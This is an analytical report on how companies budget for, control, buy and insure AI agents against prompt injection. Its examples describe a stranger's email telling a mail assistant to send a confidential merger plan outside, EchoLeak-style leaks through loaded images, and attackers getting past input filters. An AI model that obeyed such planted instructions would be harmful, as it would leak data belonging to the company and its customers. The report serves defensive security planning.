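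Both publishers have an interest in their results. BCG advises security vendors and investors as well as CISOs, and tells investors that AI is "fueling more demand" for security companies. IANS accepts no outside money for the research and doesn't pay respondents, but it sells advice to CISOs, who can use evidence of tight budgets to ask for more money. These interests don't show that the numbers are wrong, and how each firm finds its respondents probably matters more. IANS goes back to executives it has already vetted and adds others from a range of CISO audiences.

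BCG also stresses that the 12 percent growth was "well above the expected 7%." The 7 percent figure came from about 300 people in May 2025, and the 12 percent figure from 302 people in March 2026. Some of the difference may come from who answered, unless the two groups were largely the same people.

The IANS figures, especially the median, are the better guide to what is normal for a US company. BCG's 12 percent better describes companies that are already expanding. ETR's trend is also a reason for caution, as the share of organizations planning increases of 10 percent or more fell from 40 percent in 2024 to 26 percent in 2026. Exabeam's 74 percent looks like an outlier.

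### What a prevented incident is worth

Benchmarks show what other companies spend, but not whether the spending is worthwhile. For that, a company needs its expected annual loss (probability times cost). Take IBM's average of $5.89 million for a breach involving prompt injection, although it probably rests on only about twenty companies. With a yearly probability of 2 percent, the expected loss is:

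0.02 × $5,890,000 = $117,800

Spending the full $117,800 would be a mistake, because a company would break even only if the controls removed all of the risk, and no control for prompt injection does. The first controls also tend to help most. For example, removing an assistant's ability to send mail may prevent most thefts, while adding a second filter to the first may prevent very few more.

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb analyzed how much a company should spend on security. In their model, spending lowers the probability of a breach, but each additional dollar helps less than the last. A company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar. For the two broad families of spending-to-risk curves they studied, the best amount is never more than about 37 percent (1/e) of the loss expected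 without that spending.

In one of those families, every dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. Let E be the expected loss before any spending, z the amount spent and k a measure of how effective the spending is. The company wants to minimize its spending plus the expected loss that remains:

z + E × e^(−kz)

Setting the derivative to zero gives z = ln(kE) / k, provided that kE is greater than 1. If it isn't, even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, and the company should spend nothing. Dividing by E gives the best spending as a share of the expected loss:

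z / E = ln(kE) / kE

The function ln(x) / x reaches its maximum at x = e, where it equals 1/e. At that point the company spends an amount equal to 37 percent of its expected loss and eliminates 63 percent of that loss.

With a 2 percent probability, the ceiling is therefore about $43,000 a year. With a 10 percent probability, the expected loss is $589,000 and the ceiling about $217,000. The best amount can be far below the ceiling, depending on how much it costs to halve the remaining risk:

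| Cost of halving the risk | Best spending at 2% | Best spending at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $20,000 | $32,000 |
| $30,000 | $43,000 | $113,000 |
| $60,000 | $27,000 | $166,000 |
| $90,000 | $0 | $196,000 |

If halving the risk costs $5,000, the company soon reaches the point where reducing it further isn't worth the money. If halving it costs $90,000, the company with a 2 percent risk would do better to accept the risk or drop the project. Salespeople are wrong to present 37 percent as the recommended level of spending.

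The rule has exceptions. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed a curve that meets Gordon and Loeb's general conditions, yet the best spending under it reaches half of the expected loss. The model also assumes that a company cares only about average losses. A firm that would go bankrupt from a $5.89 million loss may reasonably spend more than the ceiling, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. Many controls also reduce several risks at once. For example, a read-only login also prevents an agent from deleting files by mistake, so the expected loss should include those accidents.

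A bigger problem is that no source measures the probability. IBM's data, combined with assumptions about how often companies have breaches at all, gave a yearly chance of about 0.2 to 1.1 percent, which puts the ceiling between $4,000 and $24,000. Someone who mistook Gartner's 32 percent for the probability of a breach would get a ceiling of $693,000. The choice of probability alone can change the answer by a factor of up to 160.

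A CISO can avoid some of this difficulty by working backward from the price. Under the 37 percent rule, an injection filter that costs $100,000 a year can be worth buying only if the expected yearly loss without it is at least $272,000. At $5.89 million per incident, that means a yearly probability of at least 4.6 percent, or about one theft every 22 years. The CISO can then ask the engineers whether they would expect thefts at least that often without the filter. They may not know, but they can discuss what the assistant can reach and who would want it. If a read-only login would give most of the same protection for $5,000, the filter is much harder to justify.

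### How CISOs get the money in practice

In Exabeam's survey, 63 percent of leaders said they measure the value of security with quantified returns, such as risk reduction models. Anyone who builds such a model for attacks on AI has to make up its most important number. That may be one reason 32 percent called AI the hardest investment to justify, although the question wasn't limited to spending on protecting AI.

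Incidents at other companies seldom lead to larger security budgets. Among the IANS respondents whose budgets grew, only 3 percent cited a major breach in their industry, while 48 percent cited greater business or operational risk. In RH-ISAC's survey, CISOs expecting a larger budget mostly credited company growth (37 percent) or the usual annual change (34 percent), and only 7 percent credited an incident or breach. The disclosure of a flaw like EchoLeak may therefore help a CISO explain a request, but it probably won't increase the budget much by itself. Budget cuts also have little to do with risk, as 78 percent of the IANS respondents whose budgets shrank blamed company-wide cost-cutting.

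Compliance is useful for justifying a security budget because the argument doesn't depend on how likely an incident is. If the law requires a software maker to report an exploited flaw within 24 hours, the company must pay for a way to detect and report one, however rare such flaws are. BCG names growing compliance requirements, along with AI, as a reason for higher spending. The evidence from retail is weaker, with 16 percent of RH-ISAC's CISOs citing regulation as a reason for an increase, down from 27 percent a year earlier. That figure may understate the effect of compliance, because some of these CISOs have moved costs such as compliance assessments into other departments' budgets.

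Boards can push spending up without understanding it. Exabeam says companies are investing in AI because of competitive pressure and mandates to modernize, and quotes a technology company's CISO as saying "you cannot be left behind." Yet 30 percent of respondents said their biggest difficulty in defending spending was that the board didn't see how security keeps the business running. Pressure to adopt AI probably favors spending on AI tools for security over work to secure AI systems, because a board can watch a demonstration of a tool that sorts alerts but can't see a similar demonstration when an engineer removes an agent's permission to send email.

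Many CISOs also justify their budgets by what their peers spend. IANS encourages this. Its invitation to the *2026 CISO Compensation and Budget Benchmark Survey* (2026) promises participants data "to justify budget requests," and its 2025 report suggests warning executives about the risk of falling behind. The argument works because finance departments understand comparisons, but the result depends on the choice of peers. In 2025, security took 10.9 percent of the IT budget in IANS's general survey and 5.8 percent in RH-ISAC's survey of retail and hospitality companies. A retailer that spends 6 percent is therefore badly underfunded by the first survey and about average by the second. Peer benchmarks are also circular, because if every company copies the average, it doesn't measure what any of them could lose.

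Leaders' statements that they need more money don't help much either, because few heads of any department would tell a survey that they have enough. In ISG's survey, 58 percent called current budgets insufficient for AI-related risks. In EY's, 85 percent of those using AI in cybersecurity called their budgets insufficient for AI-enabled threats.

The most persuasive argument for security spending may be that it makes AI adoption possible. Kakolowski says that the organizations with the most momentum use the business's interest in AI "as a lever" to fund security. Suppose an insurer expects a claims-handling assistant to save $2 million a year, but its legal department won't approve the launch without access controls and an audit trail that cost $150,000. The insurer will probably pay, even if nobody can say how likely an attack is. Gordon and Loeb's ceiling doesn't limit this purchase, because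 the return includes the savings from the assistant as well as the losses that the controls prevent.

Justifying the budget this way also includes security in a project's cost from the start, when it is easiest to restrict what an agent can reach. But it directs money toward projects with a sponsor and a business case. Employees' use of free chatbots through personal accounts has neither, even though shadow AI incidents were common among the breached organizations IBM studied.

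## The controls companies actually use

Most companies protect their AI with security tools they already owned. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, and Sounil Yu, who created a widely used security framework, asked security professionals how their organizations secure AI, and more than 300 answered. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) ranks the sources of these controls. General-purpose tools and processes came first, followed by features that AI and cloud providers build into their products, controls that companies build themselves, and finally products made specifically for AI security.

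Respondents worried most about the data flowing through agents and the credentials agents use. Both were among the assets least likely to have a dedicated control.

### Who answered, and what counts as dedicated

Zeltser and Yu surveyed volunteers rather than a random sample. In *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions*, Zeltser invited anyone whose job included securing AI to answer ten questions anonymously and share the survey with a peer. SANS Institute, which trains security staff and where Zeltser is a faculty fellow, spread the invitation further in a press release, *The AI Security Decisions No One Has Benchmarked Yet* (2026). People who respond to such a call probably think about AI security more than most, so dedicated controls may be even rarer at a typical company.

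Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), a more conventional survey, found much the same. A research firm polled 300 security executives at US companies with at least 3,000 employees. Three-quarters used existing tools to cover their AI, 11 percent had dedicated tools, and 64 percent were evaluating them. A third said they had no technical controls for AI. Since 75 and 33 percent add up to 108, at least 8 percent must have given both answers, perhaps because they weren't sure whether a general tool counted as an AI control.

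Existing vendors may keep their lead. In a Check Point survey, 37 percent of respondents planned to invest mainly in consolidating around their existing vendors, and 20 percent mainly in specialist AI security tools, according to TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds*. Check Point is itself an established vendor, so the result favors its business.

Zeltser uses "dedicated control" to mean one set up for a particular type of asset. A company's existing login system can provide one, without any AI security product, by giving the mail assistant its own account with credentials that expire after an hour. Relying on general tools therefore doesn't fully explain why agents lack dedicated controls, because in many companies nobody has configured those tools for agents.

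### Worried about agents, but not protecting them

The orchestration layer, runtime data and the agent's identity were the types of asset least likely to have dedicated controls. The orchestration layer is the software that connects a model to its tools and data, which for the mail assistant is the program that calls the mail server. Runtime data is the prompts, retrieved documents and memory the agent works from, such as the messages the assistant reads. The agent's identity is the credentials it acts with, such as the assistant's login.

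The security professionals surveyed most often named runtime data and agent identities as worries, and they are right to worry about both. An indirect injection reaches the model through runtime data, as in EchoLeak, and the agent's credentials largely determine how much damage follows. Their concerns here match the disclosed exploits better than their controls do.

The mismatch is more reasonable than it sounds. People worry about what they haven't protected yet, so some mismatch would appear even if every company protected its assets in a sensible order. Agents are also newer than the code and cloud servers that existing tools cover. Zeltser thinks many companies were eager to deploy agents and applied those tools to whatever looked familiar.

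AI-generated code was the most common AI asset. Fewer than half of the organizations that had it gave it a dedicated control, and almost nobody named it as their main worry. That makes sense for engineers' code, which usually goes through the same reviews and scans whether a person or an AI wrote it, but less so for a script that a sales manager creates with a chatbot and runs without telling anyone.

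Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between systems, found a similar gap among 1,100 decision-makers. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 69 percent thought limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But only 25 percent named explicitly defined permissions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any control. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that guardrails, the instructions and constraints built into the AI itself, ranked near the top.

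Respondents had only two choices, so some of the other 75 percent may have defined permissions too. In *The Governance Gap* (2026), the investment firm Georgian surveyed 252 technical decision-makers at business software companies and found that 40 percent use lists of allowed actions. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that the others hold back because it is hard to say in advance what a new agent should be allowed to do. Companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, he said, "but that day rarely comes."

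### What each control does when the mail assistant is fooled

BCG has the most detailed figures on specific controls:

| Control | In use | Piloting |
|---|---|---|
| Formal AI governance | 41% | 31% |
| Managing secrets and replacing access tokens | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring and logging of agents | 23% | 37% |
| Shadow AI monitoring | 19% | 24% |
| Guardrails for agent actions | 17% | 34% |
| Prompt injection detection | 16% | 27% |
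| Governance of non-human identities | 13% | 31% |

Only 70 people answered this question, although BCG's article presents these as results from a survey of about 300 leaders. The 16 percent who use prompt injection detection are about 11 people. Even if the 70 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 7 to 25 percent.

Suppose a stranger sends an email instructing the mail assistant to find an unpublished merger plan and send it to an outside address.

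An input filter scans the email before the model reads it. It may well stop a crude instruction copied from the web, but skilled attackers got past nearly every filter that researchers tested. The filter also does nothing about the more ordinary leak, an employee pasting the plan into a chatbot, unless it checks for confidential data as well as attacks.

Least privilege means giving the assistant only the access its task needs, so it cannot send the plan even if the model follows the email's instructions. It also limits accidental leaks. Many agents have far more access than a summarizer needs. According to Netskope (2026), a security vendor, agents can make changes in collaboration tools at 53 percent of organizations, in email at 40 percent and in code repositories at 25 percent. At 8 percent, they can make changes in the system that manages logins, so an agent following malicious instructions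 could give itself more access.

Human approval holds an outgoing message until someone presses "send." It is the most common control in Georgian's survey, at 75 percent. It works best for rare actions that a reviewer can easily judge, such as a payment to a new account. It wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, in which data left when a browser loaded an image, because nobody would think to require approval for loading an image. Approval also catches ordinary mistakes, which are more common than attacks. In the past year, made-up answers caused business errors for 40 percent of Georgian's respondents, while 14 percent had a prompt injection or jailbreak.

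Human approval is expensive at scale. Companies will soon run thousands of agents, according to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026). If 1,000 agents each ask for approval 20 times a day and each check takes 30 seconds, the company needs about 21 full-time reviewers. They would also get bored and start approving almost anything.

Logging records that the assistant read the email, opened the plan and sent it. It doesn't prevent any of this by itself, and 91 percent of organizations in Netskope's survey learn what an agent did only after it has acted. To stop the assistant, someone would have to notice the log entry and intervene within seconds. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, reports that detection and response take an average of 15 hours, based on a survey of 600 CISOs by the security company Trellix. Logs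 are still useful for finding out which other files the assistant opened and whether the company has to notify anyone. They also provide a count of attempts, which most risk registers lack.

Companies may overestimate how much their logs capture. In Illumio's survey, 84 percent said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

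Data loss prevention (DLP) works well on data with a fixed form, such as card numbers, and on documents with a confidentiality label. DLP may block the merger plan if the assistant forwards it unchanged, but a summary may contain none of the original sentences, and software that compares text with known patterns will probably miss it. Only 8 percent of organizations in Netskope's survey had controls that judge content by its meaning. The survey also found that 88 percent can't tell an employee's personal AI account from a corporate one, which matters more for shadow AI because they can't block uploads to the first while allowing them to the second. Netskope sells DLP software and benefits if buyers think their current product is out of date, but the problem with reworded text is real.

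### Do companies with more controls suffer less?

BCG says the controls it studied are "well-correlated to better cybersecurity" and that companies with more of them were far less likely to report significant harm. It compares 18 respondents who had at least seven active controls with 26 who had three or fewer. Depending on the threat, 18 to 29 percent of those with more controls reported significant harm, compared with 30 to 46 percent of those with fewer.

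The gap is widest for attackers exploiting vulnerabilities in AI, at 24 percent against 46 percent, which would fit 4 people out of 17 and 12 out of 26. If controls made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in five. For data leakage, the gap is 29 percent against 36 percent, and one more yes from the first group would have nearly closed it.

BCG also leaves out the 26 respondents who had four to six controls. If controls reduce harm, that group should fall between the other two, and BCG could easily have shown whether it does.

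Many of the "active" controls must be pilots. The three groups had at least 7 × 18 + 4 × 26 = 230 active controls, but the percentages in use across BCG's whole list come to only about 146. A company that is testing injection detection on one team's chatbot is counted as having an active control, even though the test can't protect its other systems.

Reverse causation could make the benefit of controls look smaller in BCG's chart than it really is. Companies often buy controls after an incident, and companies that monitor their agents discover more incidents. Both would make the companies with more controls look worse. General maturity is a more serious problem. A company with seven AI controls probably also patches quickly and has enough staff, and these may be what prevents the harm. IBM's comparison of companies with and without access controls has the same weakness. BCG already scores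 its respondents' overall maturity, so it could compare companies at the same level, although splitting the 44 respondents further would leave very few in each group.

Georgian warns that causality between guardrails and incidents "is not implied" by its results. It is safer to read BCG's chart the same way. The good reasons to think some of these controls work come from how the controls operate and from tests, and BCG's comparison adds very little evidence.

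### General tools or dedicated ones

The case for general tools is that the controls that still work after an attacker has manipulated a model are mostly ordinary ones, such as restricted logins, which companies already have the software and staff to run. A new product also may not address companies' main barriers to securing AI. When Pentera asked respondents for their two biggest, 50 percent named a lack of expertise and 48 percent named limited visibility into AI use, while 36 percent named a lack of dedicated tools and 17 percent a lack of money.

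HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, argues the opposite in *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026). It says many security programs are still built for static models and traditional software, while agents can act on their own across several systems. The argument has some force, because a login system treats a tricked assistant's actions as authorized work. HiddenLayer also acknowledges that attackers routinely bypass guardrails, so its argument is a better case for monitoring and testing than for buying another filter.

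General controls are not enough when the task itself requires dangerous access. An assistant that answers customers has to read strangers' emails, look up their accounts and write back, so by design it meets all three conditions for data theft. The company can restrict each lookup to the account of the customer who wrote, which is a very good general control. But if the assistant also needs information about other customers, say to settle a dispute between two of them, something has to judge whether each reply reveals too much, and existing tools are bad at that.

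Companies should therefore make full use of their general tools first and buy dedicated ones only for the steps that remain. Zeltser gives similar advice. Many companies could find out where they stand with a simple test, for example by sending the assistant an email with a harmless hidden instruction and seeing which control, if any, reacts. According to IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, 66 percent of 113 CISOs had an AI policy, but 71 percent hadn't tested their AI systems at all.

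### Who answers for the result

In Zeltser and Yu's survey, the CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organizations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared accountability, with none primarily responsible, and another one in eight said their organization hadn't decided who was accountable.

Pentera's respondents reported much more shared responsibility. 56 percent said several teams owned AI security together, and 20 percent named the security team alone. The difference probably comes from the questions, since Zeltser and Yu asked who was accountable for decisions and Pentera asked who owned the security of AI systems. A CISO can decide that agents need short-lived credentials while the infrastructure team issues them, so the same company could accurately give different answers to the two surveys.

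Respondents at organizations without settled accountability were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. Zeltser takes this as a sign that many of these organizations haven't deliberately decided how to handle AI security. That may be so, but one-eighth of 300 respondents is fewer than 40 people, and a company that barely uses AI would have little reason to appoint an owner or set up controls.

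Even a formal program may exist mainly on paper. The SANS Institute asked leaders and practitioners the same question in 2026, and 50 percent of leaders but only 36 percent of practitioners said they had a formal program for managing AI risk. SANS calls this a real difference in perception, but the two groups answered separately and may work at different companies, which could explain part of the gap. Still, the gap is a reason to treat BCG's figure of 41 percent for formal governance with some caution, since BCG surveyed leaders.

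Unclear ownership does the most harm during an incident. In the *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026) from ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, 56 percent of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. If the mail assistant starts forwarding files at night, someone needs the authority to switch it off, even if the sales team objects.

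Nandakumara argues that the business leader who approved the agent should own the outcome, and the CISO should own the limits on what it can access and do, and how quickly someone can stop it. A sales director who had to answer for a leaked customer list would then have a reason to accept an assistant with fewer permissions. This division would also take some pressure off CISOs, who, according to Pogorelec, worry about their own liability. Nandakumara adds that regulators and courts have consistently held the company that deployed an agent responsible for what it does, whoever supplied it.

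## Buying and insuring AI: what questionnaires, contracts and policies ask

If a company will have to answer for an AI agent's actions, the cheapest time to limit the damage is before it buys the agent. Suppose a large retailer wants to buy a customer-service agent that will read customers' emails, look up their orders and issue refunds. Such a purchase usually involves an intake form, a security questionnaire, a check of certificates, some testing and a contract, followed by another review at renewal. The retailer's insurers also assess the risk when they decide what to cover.

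Prompt injection is much less prominent in buying and insuring AI than on OWASP's list. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI questionnaire covers data handling in far more detail than prompt injection, and the standard insurance exclusions for generative AI mostly concern physical harm and wrongs such as libel.

### Intake, and what the 64 percent measures

At intake, the customer-service manager tells the security team what the agent is for, which data it will read and what it can do without approval. The team uses the answers to decide how much checking the product needs. An agent that pays refunds needs far more checking than a tool that suggests newsletter subject lines.

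In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64 percent of organizations said they had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deploying them, up from 37 percent in 2025. The Forum says the share nearly doubled, but it rose by about three-quarters.

The World Economic Forum's question lets each respondent decide what counts as an assessment. The retailer could answer yes if someone spends ten minutes reading the supplier's security page, or if a team spends two weeks attacking the agent. It could also answer yes if half its departments buy AI tools without telling anyone, because the question covers whether a process exists, not how many tools go through it. The sample isn't limited to companies either. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* describes 804 respondents from 92 countries, including academics and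 people from civil society.

Most of the CISOs in the IANS survey hadn't tested their AI systems at all. This is compatible with the Forum's result if most assessments consist of putting questions to the supplier.

The 64 percent is made up of 40 percent who review their AI tools periodically and 24 percent who review them once. A single review is a poor fit for AI products because the supplier can replace the underlying model at any time afterward.

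### A questionnaire with 320 questions

The retailer could write its own questionnaire, but many buyers use a shared one so that suppliers don't have to answer the same questions in different forms. American universities, for example, have EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*. For AI products, the Cloud Security Alliance publishes the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), in which suppliers answer questions such as whether they review their audit policies annually, and justify their answers.

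The questionnaire has 320 questions, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026). They follow the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a list of 247 controls, or things an organization should do to secure an AI system. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists the previous version's 243 controls. The table counts the controls in that list and estimates the number of questions by assuming about 1.3 per control.

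| Subject | Controls | Share of controls | Questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data security and privacy | 24 | 10% | 31 |
| Encryption and keys | 21 | 9% | 27 |
| Identity and access | 19 | 8% | 25 |
| Supply chain | 16 | 7% | 21 |
| Application security | 15 | 6% | 19 |
| Data center security | 15 | 6% | 19 |
| Model security | 13 | 5% | 17 |
| Prompt injection (part of application security) | 4 | 2% | 5 |

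Which controls to count in the last row is a judgment call. I included those on checking inputs, setting boundaries for agents, isolating tools, and separating instructions from data. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) also mentions prompt injection under six other application controls, such as threat modeling and security testing. Including those brings the total to ten, still fewer than the controls for data center security, which cover hazards such as fire and water damage.

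This balance reflects the matrix's history more than anyone's view of the risk. Bregkou explains that the AI matrix contains all of the Alliance's older matrix for cloud services. Its attention to data happens to match buyers' concerns. In the World Economic Forum's survey, data leaks through generative AI became the leading AI concern for 2026, at 34 percent, while concern about attackers' growing capabilities fell from 47 to 29 percent.

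A few well-chosen questions would be enough, and some of the existing ones are well chosen. To check an agent's boundaries, the Alliance tells auditors to request a list of the agent's roles, the interfaces it can call and the actions it may take, then verify that technical controls enforce those limits. To check that tools are isolated, auditors look at restrictions on what can leave the isolated environment. If the retailer gets honest answers on both, it will know whether a stranger's email could trigger a $5,000 refund and whether stolen order data could get out.

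AIS-15, the control on separating instructions from data, is less useful. It calls for mechanisms that let the model "clearly distinguish" a user's instructions from data and from the developer's instructions. David C of the NCSC says that LLMs have no such boundary built in. The Alliance's auditors look for markers around the user's text, structured formats and similar techniques. Adaptive attackers nearly always beat these techniques in Nasr and colleagues' tests. A "yes" on AIS-15 shows that the supplier has thought about the problem, but the retailer shouldn't relax its refund limits because of it.

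The supplier also fills in the questionnaire itself, and wanting the sale gives it a reason to answer favorably. The Alliance's public registry has two levels for AI products. Level 1 requires only a self-assessment, while Level 2 requires a third-party audit.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 leave out

Suppliers often answer a questionnaire by attaching certificates. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's examination of a service provider's controls. Security is always in scope, and the provider can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. For example, the auditor might check that the supplier removes the accounts of employees who leave. The standard does not require the auditor to test the refund agent with a malicious email.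 Under the Alliance's guidelines, auditors who receive a SOC 2 report should check whether its scope included AI risks.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI. A certified supplier has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and set up a way to review and improve its work, but its agents can still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

Bregkou compared ISO/IEC 42001 with the Alliance's matrix and found that the standard fully matches 145 of the 247 controls, partly matches 97 and omits five. This overlap doesn't mean that a certificate answers most of the questionnaire, because Bregkou describes the standard as setting requirements and high-level objectives, which the matrix turns into specific measures. A match means that both documents address a subject, and doesn't show that anyone has tried attacking the product.

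The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to try to fill the gap, as a "SOC 2 for AI agents." According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, its more than 50 controls cover prompt injection and unauthorized agent actions, which existing certifications don't. But it can't replace those certifications. Bregkou found that it omits 104 of the matrix's controls, 97 of them because it deliberately leaves ordinary IT security to SOC 2 and similar standards.

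Bregkou lists prompt injection among the few AI-specific subjects on which the Alliance's matrix goes beyond AIUC-1, which seems to contradict Zeltser. Bregkou is referring to AIS-15, a control that requires a particular mechanism. AIUC-1 can address injection without requiring that mechanism, which doesn't work reliably, so leaving it out isn't much of a defect. The Alliance also benefits if its matrix looks more complete than AIUC-1.

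### Trying the product

Testing can be cheap if the retailer knows what it wants to find out. It could set up the agent with invented customers and orders, then send the agent an email telling it to refund someone else's purchase. If the agent obeys, the retailer can check whether the refund limit stopped the payment. It can use the OWASP list as a checklist for further attacks.

The supplier should also hand over its own test report, including the model version, the number of tries and whether the attackers could adapt.

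Some flaws will remain at launch. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tell auditors to check whether the buyer requires evidence that the supplier fixed the problems, and whether someone formally accepts the risk when a fix has to wait. Someone then has to decide whether to launch with a known flaw, rather than letting it through because the purchasing deadline has arrived. For example, a customer-service director who has to sign for a known flaw in the refund agent may decide to launch the first version without the ability to pay refunds.

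### Where the model comes from

Some buyers reject a product because of its model's country of origin, before anyone tests it. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) covers a report that the Republican chairs of two US House committees published on November 20. Its examples of American companies that use Chinese models with downloadable weights, which are cheap and easy to adapt, include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call the trend a security risk, warn that companies would need years to remove the models, and recommend barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

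The retailer may not know the issue affects it, because a supplier can build its agent on a Chinese model without saying so. The questionnaire should therefore ask which model the agent uses, who trained it and who runs it. The last two questions cover separate risks. If the supplier runs a downloaded Chinese model on servers in Ohio, customers' emails don't have to go to China, but the model could still have hidden behavior that someone trained into it, and testing can't rule that out. That is also true of models from other countries, though a buyer may reasonably trust some developers and governments more than others.

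A company with federal contracts may decide whether to use a model on political risk alone, because a ban would force it to replace the model at short notice, whether or not the model had caused any problems.

Buyers outside the United States can apply the same reasoning to American suppliers. The World Economic Forum reports that Copenhagen and some German federal agencies have begun moving to cloud services under national or regional control, partly because they worry about foreign jurisdiction over their data. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions that the Trump administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A European retailer whose refund agent depended on one of these models would have had good reason to count its American origin as a supply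 risk.

A model's origin probably appeals to buyers as a criterion partly because it is easy to check. But origin doesn't measure how well a model resists prompt injection, so a company that uses it to choose between two models may pick the more vulnerable one.

### Who pays under the contract

The contract should settle whether the supplier may train on the retailer's data, how long it keeps the data, and who pays if something goes wrong. Training and retention need separate clauses because a supplier that promises never to train on customers' emails can still store them for years, and an attacker who breaks in can steal them.

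In their standard business terms in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to train on customers' content by default and capped most of their own liability at about a year's fees. They also promised to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, but that promise didn't cover losses from prompt injection. Providers revise their terms often and negotiate with large customers, so the retailer has to read the version attached to its own order.

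Such a cap matters a lot for a cheap product. If the retailer pays $120,000 a year for the agent and a theft of customer data costs $2 million, the cap limits its recovery to 6 percent of the loss. To recover even that much, the retailer would have to show that the supplier broke the contract. The supplier could reply that its agent worked as described and that the retailer chose to connect it to a public email address.

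CSIS concludes that liability caps shift the remaining risk from AI vendors to the companies that deploy their products, and then to consumers. A retailer with bargaining power could ask for a higher cap on data breaches, prompt notice of security incidents, access to the agent's logs and a warning before the supplier changes the model. The last two cost the supplier little and may be easier to get than a higher cap.

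A vendor can keep a generous promise to pay only if it has the money. According to CSIS, OpenAI's insurance reportedly covers up to about $300 million, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds. A flaw in a widely used model could lead thousands of customers to make claims against the same company at once.

### What the new exclusions remove

The retailer can also try to transfer the risk to an insurer. The changes to policies that have attracted the most attention are three exclusions that took effect in January 2026, which insurers can choose whether to add. They come from Verisk, whose ISO unit (the Insurance Services Office, not the standards body) writes model wording for American insurers.

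*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big "I", a trade association for insurance agents, describes what each exclusion removes. CG 40 47, the broadest, applies to general liability policies and removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to product liability policies and removes cover for bodily injury and property damage. The definition of generative AI includes any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, so the refund agent qualifies.

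With CG 40 47 in its policy, the retailer would have no general liability cover if the agent falsely told a customer's employer that the customer was a thief. The exclusions matter much less if a hidden instruction makes the agent leak order data, because companies normally rely on a cyber policy for that. The exclusions therefore don't show how the insurance industry as a whole views prompt injection.

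Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes a much broader exclusion, which the insurer Berkley introduced for policies covering directors' decisions, professional errors and the management of employee benefits. It removes coverage for claims over almost any use of AI, including a failure to notice that someone else's content was AI-generated.

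Nobody seems to know how many policies contain the exclusions. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests. But approval doesn't require an insurer to use an exclusion. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the three exclusions, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95 percent of insurers would do so immediately, but Testudo sells replacement cover and would gain business if they did.

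### Whether a cyber policy covers prompt injection

*RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) summarizes what the research organization RAND found in insurers' filings with state regulators. Some insurers exclude AI losses, some expressly cover them, and the largest group's policies don't mention them. RAND identified that group by elimination, so its size is uncertain. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI losses may well be covered, but it is more likely to end up in a dispute.

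Such a dispute could arise over prompt injection. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, add-ons and exclusions, and classifies each combination as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position. In its example of silence, it is unclear whether injecting a prompt into a company's LLM counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System," the event that many cyber claims depend on.

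Both sides would have a case. The insurer could argue that the attacker never accessed anything, because they only sent an email to an address open to anyone, and the agent opened the order records with its own valid login. The retailer could argue that an outsider manipulated a computer to obtain data they had no right to see, and that how they did it shouldn't matter. The retailer's argument seems closer to what a buyer of cyber insurance expects, but a court will look at the exact wording of the policy.

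A loss without an attacker is harder still. If the agent misreads a refund policy and refunds 4,000 orders, there may be no unauthorized access. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) notes that cyber insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack, and that agents raise new problems for those definitions.

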